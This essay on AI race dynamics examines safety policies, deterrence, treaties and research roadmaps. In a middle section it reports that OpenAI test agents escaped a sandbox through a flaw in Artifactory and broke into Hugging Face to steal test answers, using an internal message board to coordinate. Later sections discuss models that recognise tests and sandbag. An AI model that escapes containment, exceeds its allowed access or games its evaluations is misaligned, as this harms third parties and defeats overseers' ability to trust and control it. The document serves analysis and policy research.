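Competition was not the only reason, however. A company with no rivals would also have run into two problems that Anthropic (2026) describes in its announcement of the new policy. First, some thresholds turned out to be too vague to use. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and by the time a long laboratory study is finished, stronger models are available. Second, some of the planned safeguards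 may be impossible for any company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

Blaming competitors is also convenient for a company that wants to stay free to change its plans. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless from any developer. That loss of trust itself makes coordination harder, because a rival deciding whether to wait for Anthropic now knows that Anthropic has previously withdrawn a promise to wait.

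### Shorter tests and hurried releases

There is less evidence on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. If the reports are right, competition could explain the change, but so could automation, because OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests and reserves slower, deeper studies for cases that need them. Judging whether OpenAI became less careful would require knowing which tests it dropped, as well as how long its reviews took.

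An opinion piece in Built In makes a stronger allegation about OpenAI's "code red", an internal emergency in which the company moved resources to ChatGPT after Google released Gemini 3. The writer argues that this sped up deployment before the technology or its safeguards were ready. The emergency suggests that a competitor's product can change OpenAI's priorities within days or weeks. But a critic would have to identify a check that the company skipped or a warning that it overruled to show that it became less careful.

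OpenAI has also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved the work on biology and cybersecurity into the teams that build the systems. An assessor who works for the builders may find it harder to object to a launch. But The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that warnings sent to a central team can end up filed and forgotten, and that many security organisations have made the same change and called it an improvement. So the reorganisation is weak evidence either way.

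### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a locked-down environment to test the hacking skills of several models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. They turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into a message board, and later used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to their test.

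OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend a total of six days at its premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. OpenAI conceded in its own report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

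OpenAI then slowed down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The incident was one reason for the slowdown, and another was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, which had taken no part in the attack, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity.

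Some experts thought OpenAI should have stopped sooner. They told Fortune that the models behind the attack may already have been in the category for which the company's policy requires a temporary halt (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, 2026). This remains an allegation. Under the policy, an internal advisory group weighs all the evidence about a model's capability and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so an outsider who disputes the judgement can hardly prove a breach.

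### Would it have happened without competition?

The best argument that rivalry contributed to the incident concerns monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The expanded system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. OpenAI also says that securing its research environment has brought "great cost and delays". A company with close rivals has a reason to put off such measures, and OpenAI introduced many of them within weeks once it had to.

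But that is an inference about motive, and OpenAI may have misjudged where the danger lay. A monopolist that made the same mistake would have saved the same 20%. Similarly, the labs in Gan's model hurry partly out of impatience, not only to beat each other.

Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release, so the cause was probably not specific to OpenAI. But this doesn't distinguish the effects of competition from those of technical difficulty, because all three companies compete and train similar systems. A laboratory without rivals would still have had to contain agents that can find flaws nobody knows about, though it might have reached that point later, after more study of weaker models.

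METR investigated how the agents behaved, not how OpenAI's managers set priorities, so its investigation was unlikely to settle whether competition made the company less careful. A record of someone rejecting better monitoring to protect a release date would be strong evidence that it did. Without such a record, it is plausible that competition made the warning signs easier to miss, but there is no good reason to think that removing competition would have prevented the escape.

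### Releases that companies delayed

The pause suggests that AI companies can show restraint even when they are rivals. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cybersecurity. OpenAI did so without a matching promise from its main competitor. A week later, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, which makes a delay especially unwelcome.

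OpenAI does not seem to have lost its position either, since by November its newest model was level with Anthropic's at the top of Epoch's index. But the full pause lasted only two weeks, and some work continued under stricter controls. Waiting three months, as Alder and Birch would have to, might do a company much more harm. Competing companies can still be careful when carelessness is expensive and visible, and OpenAI had selfish reasons of this kind. After its agents had attacked another business, a second escape could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, and frightened off investors.

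### The race to the top

Anthropic has tried to use this. Amodei describes the company's strategy as showing that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially, which makes companies compete on safety. He calls this a race to the top. If customers prefer models that are less likely to cause an accident, and researchers prefer an employer they trust, careless developers lose sales and staff until they improve.

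The clearest sign that competition can encourage care is that companies copy each other's safety measures. Within a few months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies have also installed filters against requests for help with biological weapons, similar to those Anthropic activated in May 2025. California, New York and the European Union then began to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic's staff also built better filters because they had to comply with the company's own policy.

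This is mostly Anthropic's assessment of its own influence, and other companies might have written such policies anyway. Still, the practice has lasted. Google DeepMind (2025) has kept revising its framework, and in April 2026 it added a new category of capability levels to track. The effect on customers and recruits is harder to establish. Anthropic has prospered while advertising caution, but this doesn't prove that buyers chose it for being cautious.

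A common objection to the idea of a race to the top is that a company can set an example only while it stays near the frontier, so it has to keep up with the rivals it hopes to improve. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard is limited in this way, because the company will make an effort but will not necessarily delay a model. Outsiders can also reward only the safety measures they can see. Anyone can check whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, but nobody outside OpenAI could see which of its internal tests went unmonitored.

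Supporters can reply that if the careful companies left, the careless ones would set the standard. That is a good reply if a careful company improves its rivals' safety more than it speeds them up. But if its AI models also spur rivals to hurry, its presence could do more harm than good, and an extra competitor adds danger in most of the race models. Nobody has compared the size of the two effects.

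Amodei has partly accepted the objection. He now thinks investing in risk prevention is not enough without pacing. He hasn't abandoned the idea of a race to the top, and hopes pacing will encourage one. Anthropic has decided to admit embedded evaluators before any law requires it, to set an example for others.

### Playing out the race

Researchers can't rerun the AI industry under different rules, so some use role-play to study it. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, players run AI companies and states and decide what to develop and whom to cooperate with. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. A specialist in eliciting expert judgement questioned the game's three senior facilitators about the patterns they had seen and how their views had changed.

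In their experience, races between players were destabilising, and cooperation between states was important for avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements but often struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

The game is weak evidence about real companies. Its designers chose how technology advances and what makes it dangerous, so if racing ends badly in the game, that may only reflect their assumptions. Players have nothing of their own at stake, and they have hours to make decisions that a real board would spend months on. The findings also rest on the judgement of three people who had run the game many times, and there was no comparison group playing under less competitive rules. The game is more useful for discovering how an agreement might fail than for estimating how often it would.

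### What experts expect

In late 2025, a much larger group of 272 experts rated 24 risks that AI could pose over the following five years, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their ratings.

The experts gave competitive dynamics and AI with dangerous capabilities the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, if companies and governments carried on as usual. This was the highest score of any risk. They put the chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe at 16.6%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a purely financial disaster could qualify.

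The experts apparently thought that realistic measures could contain much of the harm from racing. In a second scenario, with pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, they still gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. Competitive dynamics was not among the five, although its chance stayed above 5%.

These figures do not show that rivalry makes companies careless, because the survey defined competitive dynamics as an AI race that increases the risk of unsafe and error-prone releases, and then asked how bad the results would be. The categories also overlap. If a company released a model too early and the model then helped someone build a weapon, that could count under several categories. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

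The survey suggests a reason AI companies could be careless even without competition. The experts considered developers of general-purpose AI and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, but users and the general public most vulnerable to them. A monopolist would also make decisions whose worst consequences fall largely on other people.

### The missing comparison

There is no comparable AI industry without competition, so nobody can check how careful these companies would have been without it. Comparing them with their own past doesn't solve this, because both rivalry and the models' capabilities have grown since 2023. A company that looks less careful today may be taking the same precautions with a far more dangerous product.

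Written policies are the strongest evidence because companies have to explain them. They show that competition has changed what at least one leading developer is willing to promise. How companies act is harder to judge, since the same company can add an exception to its policy for when rivals are careless and then pause alone the next year.

A better study would follow individual companies as their lead grows and shrinks. If a developer regularly dropped tests when a rival drew close and restored them when it was ahead, rivalry would be the likely cause. Release dates are public, but the tests that a company considered and then dropped usually are not. An embedded evaluator could record these decisions as the company makes them.

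## Why do some argue that competition is safer?

Competition may still be safer than the alternatives, even if it makes AI companies less careful. Its defenders want different kinds of competition. Some want the United States to beat China by a wide margin, while others want many developers to stay so close together that none of them wins.

### A lead for democracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that a country with superintelligence could defeat any country without it. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If AI packed a century of military research into less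 than a decade, he argues, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive, perhaps even against an enemy's nuclear weapons.

A dictator with advanced AI might be impossible to remove. Past dictators relied on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or join a coup, but a future one could program robots to obey. This is Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting the United States and its allies to develop advanced AI before China.

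He also thinks a lead would make AI safer. Suppose the United States is two years ahead when AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly. It could stop for six months to make sure it can control them, or move much of its compute to safety research, and still finish first. A two-month lead would leave too little time for either. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI with its rivals and stay out of their affairs if they accepted limits on dangerous AI.

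Kannegieter (2024) questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI could arrive by 2027, but the argument about leads doesn't depend on that date. Some of the formal models support that argument, since in them a leader can take more precautions when its closest rival is further behind.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that superintelligence would bring military dominance, but argues that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. If an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds. The United States could avoid such an attack in only three ways. First, China might not realise what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. Second, the United States might hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements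 would probably reveal it. Third, China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time left for safety.

If China can steal American research, it can keep up. Security good enough to prevent this would give China more reason to attack. Dominance would also require a sudden leap in capability, because other states could match a gradual improvement. A sudden leap leaves the least time to work out how to control the new system.

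War is far from certain, however. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until AI progress is obviously accelerating. Their disbelief would make war less likely, but it would also keep them from preparing to control superintelligence.

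The winner of a race to advanced AI might not be able to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a rival can stay close by copying or stealing models. The paper reports that security at AI companies generally reaches only level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means keeping out the most capable state hackers.

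Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn this into a game like Alder and Birch's. A supporter of racing might value racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual racing at 2 and waiting while the rival races at 0, which makes a prisoner's dilemma. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the added dangers, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring dominance. Even with these numbers, a state that races does no worse than one that waits, and it does better if its rival races. The case against racing therefore also depends on how each state's choice affects its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, while a state that races may convince its rival that it has no choice but to race too.

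A state's decision to build superintelligence can depend heavily on what it expects its rival to do. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders think there is a 10% chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence they built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will build it. They would do better to wait if they put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, or if they kept the 20% estimate but considered extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance.

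A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a project meant to beat China might find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has pursued dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. The lead may also be too short, since estimates of China's lag in late 2026 go up to nine months, well short of two years.

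Some people want both to extend the American lead and to pace AI development. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, recommend extending the lead to gain time to manage the automation of AI research. This works best if the lead comes from keeping chips and secrets from China, because faster American research would also bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

### Many developers instead of one

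Even an American victory would worry people who mainly fear concentrated power. Forethought compares a single Western AGI project with several competing ones. Competitors have the skill and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell their best systems to keep their customers, so the public gets powerful AI too. A single project would face neither pressure and would probably work so closely with the government that the two couldn't restrain each other. An insider could also more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person or group, because few outsiders would know how to find it.

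A project with enough power could ignore any checks and balances a government wrote into its charter, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business. Fist and Khan cite the Dutch East India Company as an extreme example of what a company can do with too much power. In the 17th century, it secured a global nutmeg monopoly by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the population of the Banda Islands.

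Forethought concedes that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies and might be harder to steal from, but says it could prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal. Its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay that deliberately presents only the case against centralisation, admits that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. In *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought tentatively supports a joint project, arguing that several democracies would keep each other in check.

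These objections apply to merging developers, but much less to joint limits. If every developer had to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, there would still be as many developers. A regulator that could stop them all would have considerable power, but it would not own the only powerful AI.

Competition also fails to spread power if one competitor gets far ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress accelerates fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the whole world, including whether anyone else regains power. A milder version of this problem already exists because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Fist and Khan warn that if progress speeds up, the same delay could put a company's internal models much further ahead of those available to the public. Pacing could therefore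 help to spread power.

Having several developers therefore prevents a concentration of power only as long as none of them gets far ahead. In many of the race models, close rivals also have the strongest reason to cut back on safety, which is why Aschenbrenner wants a wide gap. A defender of competition can hope for either the safety of a long lead or the balance of power of a close race, but not both.

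### Rules that protect the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large company may welcome strict rules because it can afford the auditors and lawyers and a small competitor can't. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the heads of large AI companies could use fear of AI to obtain a cartel that the government protects from start-ups and open-source developers.

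Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, makes the same charge against Amodei's call for pacing. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who have all led rival AI companies, agreed with Amodei within hours. If pacing threatened the leading companies, a sceptic would expect at least one of them to object. China suspects a similar motive at the national level and has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

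Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, and he isn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. Karpf especially criticizes the plan for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to have those supervisors, and the threat of heavy fines backs them up.

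Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over its early-warning threshold, which shows that an evaluator can resist such pressure, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

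Karpf calls the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and wants the government to enforce the rules rather than let competition decide the pace. A regulator could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on all developers and bar them for several years from working for any company they had inspected. It could also publish its tests and thresholds, so that newcomers would know the requirements and could challenge any that only the largest companies could meet. Public enforcement makes capture harder but does not rule it out, because officials also take jobs in industry.

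The charge of regulatory capture applies to some rules more than others. A licence that costs every developer the same amount protects the largest companies. A mandatory delay for models that advance the frontier mainly burdens the leader and lets other developers catch up. But if the delay applied to every large model, it could preserve the current ranking of developers.

Opponents of limits also have money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. Nvidia sells AI chips, and Parekh reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been at odds with Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. Companies can use fear of China to avoid regulation, just as they can use fear of AI to keep out competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI, for example, has argued against rules on copyrighted training material by saying they would hurt the United States in its race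 with China.

### Learning by building

Many opponents of a slowdown think that developers learn to make a technology safe by building and deploying it. Andreessen adds that delay leads to deaths, because it postpones treatments that AI would have helped to find. The economist Tyler Cowen compares AI to the printing press, whose consequences nobody foresaw, and doubts that anyone can plan for a change this large. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt new tools slowly, so AI will transform society over decades. This would leave time to correct mistakes, and the two would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who can build AI.

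Safety researchers have reason to want more capable models, because what they learn from a weak model may not hold for a stronger one, and a strong model can do some of the research itself. Fist and Khan describe a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. Ordinary commercial incentives might also be enough to make AI do what its developers intend, which is partly why Forethought has become less sure that the world needs a joint AGI project.

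A slowdown can also be badly designed. Fist and Khan fear that after a scare, politicians would rush into crude measures, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would slow research on dangerous capabilities, but it would also stop companies from using AI in medicine and industry.

These arguments are persuasive as long as people can recover from mistakes. Aircraft became safer because investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the next aircraft. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern, since OpenAI improved its monitoring within weeks. But Trent reports Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a superintelligence prevented people from correcting it, they couldn't use what they had learned.

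As a rough calculation, suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year, so that a year's delay would lead to 10 million more deaths. If the danger is an accident that kills 100 million people, the delay must lower the chance of that accident by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the danger is the death of all eight billion people, a reduction of about an eighth of a percentage point is enough, even without counting future generations.

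Safety researchers can also learn from frontier models without racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it for safety research before a more dangerous one replaces it. Testing has little value if nobody can stop after a bad result, and a race makes stopping harder. Society's defences also need time, because better AI can do little to speed up parliamentary debate or build trust between governments.

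The harm from a delay depends on what developers delay. Fist and Khan propose restricting only the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research and moving the freed researchers and compute to other work, including specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Patients would lose less than in a general slowdown, but they might still lose something, because nobody knows which treatments will need the more capable general models.

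### Agreements that bind only the honest

Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty between the United States and China fanciful because both would have a strong incentive to cheat. If they agreed to stop short of superintelligence, a country that kept its word would give up its chance of winning and might lose everything to a rival that cheated. Any government that fears superintelligence will also see what it could gain by building it first.

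He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have disarmed the other by secretly building more. If both had agreed to keep none, the first to build a few would have had an enormous advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty on superintelligence would be as unstable as a world without nuclear weapons, because a few months of secret work could be decisive.

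This is a good argument if a short lead is enough for dominance and a cheater can keep its project secret for long enough. If dominance requires a long lead, the other parties have time to discover the project and restart their own. They would also have more time if the agreement halted development well below the dangerous level, because a cheater would have further to go.

Aschenbrenner's views on espionage also weaken his case against a treaty. He thinks China can easily steal secrets from American laboratories, and if large AI projects leak that badly, a country that breaks the treaty will struggle to hide one. But China's laboratories may be harder to penetrate than America's, so an agreement couldn't rely on spies alone. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, though this depends on the verification methods.

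### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, reject both an open race and reliance on trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they warn that officials who fear defeat might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. If several powers took that chance, they write in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

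*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an alternative called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state makes a bid for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres. A state that expects this has no reason to start, since it would pay for a project it never got to use. Deterrence of this kind doesn't require treaties or trust in promises, as long as each state believes that its rivals would rather risk a confrontation than let it win.

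The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect advanced AI to help developers find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, states could threaten each other only with missiles. One state might then wrongly conclude that its rival was training a forbidden model in a data centre, strike the data centre and start a nuclear war.

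Such mistakes are easy to make, because states can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. As Rendall and colleagues point out, existing measurements are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same project and disagree about whether it was a bid for dominance. And if AI agents broke into a foreign data centre without anyone ordering them to attack, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim might mistake the accident for sabotage by a state.

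Threats deter only if they are believed, and Rendall and colleagues' doubts about attacks on a nuclear power apply here too. Stronger threats don't solve the problem, because a state that believes them may hide or fortify its data centres, making its intentions even harder to judge.

Deterrence would probably not last forever either. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer large data centres to reach a given capability, and they may learn to spread training over many sites. Rivals would then have no obvious target. States might also train AI systems specifically to overpower their adversaries, which could encourage the power-seeking that people fear from AI in general.

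Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because it could buy time and because racing also raises the risk of nuclear war. They can't say whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk. Deterrence would be less dangerous if states first agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance and set up a hotline to explain suspicious events. Both steps are forms of coordination, so deterrence works better as a backup for an agreement than as a replacement.

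### The facts in dispute

The most important disagreement is over whether a lead of a few months would bring dominance. If it would, states are tempted to race, cheat and sabotage each other, and an agreement needs very strong verification. But if dominance requires a lead of many years, a state can come second for a while without being dominated, and the main reason for racing disappears.

People also disagree about how likely developers are to make an irreversible mistake. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Someone who considers such a mistake very unlikely has good reason to emphasise the drawbacks of delay and the power of monopolies, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten could accept a long delay, provided that researchers used the time well to work on safety.

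Writers also disagree about whether China would race even if the United States held back. Aschenbrenner assumes that it would once its leaders understood what was at stake. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to be first to superintelligence, and they note that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race comes from American technology companies. China's conduct so far can't settle the question, because no one, including its leaders, has yet faced a clear choice between restraint and superintelligence.

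## What research, tests and risk limits would a shared roadmap set?

Governments that disagree about whether they are in a race can still agree on which safety problems need solving. The scientific part of a roadmap would list the research that developers and states support, the tests they all run and the limits that no AI system may cross. Scientists from rival countries have already agreed on much of the research and on what the limits should broadly cover, but they have made far less progress on the exact definitions that a tester would need.

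### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the most detailed agenda, which came out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. It began as a draft that combined recent lists of research priorities, and a steering committee and the participants commented on it over several rounds. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as officials from several governments. All of them took part as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers.

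It divides safety research into four areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI.
- **Building trustworthy systems** covers deciding how a system should behave, training it and checking the result. One method removes text about biological hazards from the training data. In one experiment, this made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than methods applied after training.
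- **Control** means monitoring a running system and stepping in when it misbehaves. It includes checking the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.
- **Societal resilience** limits the damage when prevention fails, for example through faster software repairs, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and shared reports of accidents.

The 2025 version had no separate area for resilience. Casper and Mindermann explain that misuse and malfunctions kept growing, which showed that prevention was not enough. In one competition, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model entirely, and the best open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the closed ones. Resilience also depends less on a deal between rivals than the other areas do, since a country that repairs its software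 quickly is safer whatever foreign developers decide.

The contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities. A government with money for two research programmes could use the document to list candidates but would have to choose among them itself.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but it sets no agenda. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for this series of reports. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full control of its content. The report documents, for example, that some models can recognise when someone is testing them, while the Singapore Consensus proposes research on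 what to do about it. A roadmap needs shared evidence as well as a research agenda, because rivals who disagree about the facts are unlikely to agree on risk limits.

### From a research question to a standard

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote that it might be in a test. According to Casper and Mindermann, Apollo concluded that its results could not be reliable evidence of how the model would really behave. A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules that it would otherwise break.

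Casper and Mindermann treat this as an open problem and describe no finished standard. Getting to one would take roughly five steps:

1. Researchers measure how often models recognise tests and whether they then behave differently.
2. They develop remedies. Casper and Mindermann suggest removing the cues that give a test away, making tests harder to game and watching for suspicious behaviour while a test runs.
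3. They check that the remedies work. They could train a model to hide a known ability, for instance, and see whether the improved test finds it.
4. Testers agree on what to report, so that others can repeat their work. Casper and Mindermann's list includes the version of the system, the task, the methods used to draw out its full ability and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk.
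5. Developers or governments set a pass mark and a consequence. A test might count only if the model can tell it from ordinary use no more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A developer without a valid test would have to treat its model as dangerous.

The 55% is only an illustration, and negotiators would probably argue over the real figure, because a strict pass mark could delay a launch by months. They would also have to keep the tests secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass. Casper and Mindermann describe an ideal arrangement that hides the model's parameters from the evaluator and the evaluator's choice of tests from the developer. Researchers know that such systems are possible, but few developers have built them.

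### Red lines, thresholds and safety cases

Roadmaps set capability thresholds below the red lines so that developers notice when they are approaching one. Crossing a threshold triggers closer testing or stronger safeguards, and the developer has to make a safety case before it continues.

A red line might forbid any system that substantially helps people make biological weapons. The threshold might be outperforming specialists on questions about laboratory work with viruses, which frontier models have already done, according to Casper and Mindermann. That doesn't prove they have crossed the red line, but under such a roadmap their developers would have to run slower, more realistic studies.

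The best-known list of red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists that began in Oxford in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It proposes that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
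- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The scientists wanted tests for these lines to exist before any system came close to crossing them. But the statement doesn't define how large a serious loss is, so it can't settle whether OpenAI's agents crossed the line on cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face. Testing for breaches of the line on misleading regulators depends on solving test awareness, since a model that hides its abilities whenever it recognises a test would cross that line without anyone noticing.

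The next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds below each red line. Developers of models above a threshold would have to submit a quantitative safety case that could convince the scientific community, and states could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release. The latest meeting listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, held in Shanghai in July 2025, addressed misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

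Researchers can't yet meet the standard proposed in Venice. Tests reveal only the worst behaviour that testers manage to find, and Casper and Mindermann conclude that established methods cannot give high confidence about the worst that a model could do. If a roadmap required a safety case that met the Venice standard today, it would stop every model above the threshold. Some of the scientists might welcome that halt, but a government could agree to it while thinking it had agreed only to tests. A more achievable safety case would rely partly on control, by showing that monitors would catch a dangerous action if the model attempted one.

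The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and so has the Chinese developer Z.ai. The campaign's own plan is only for a UN resolution or a ministerial statement to open negotiations by that deadline, so governments would not have had enforceable limits in time even if they had followed it exactly.

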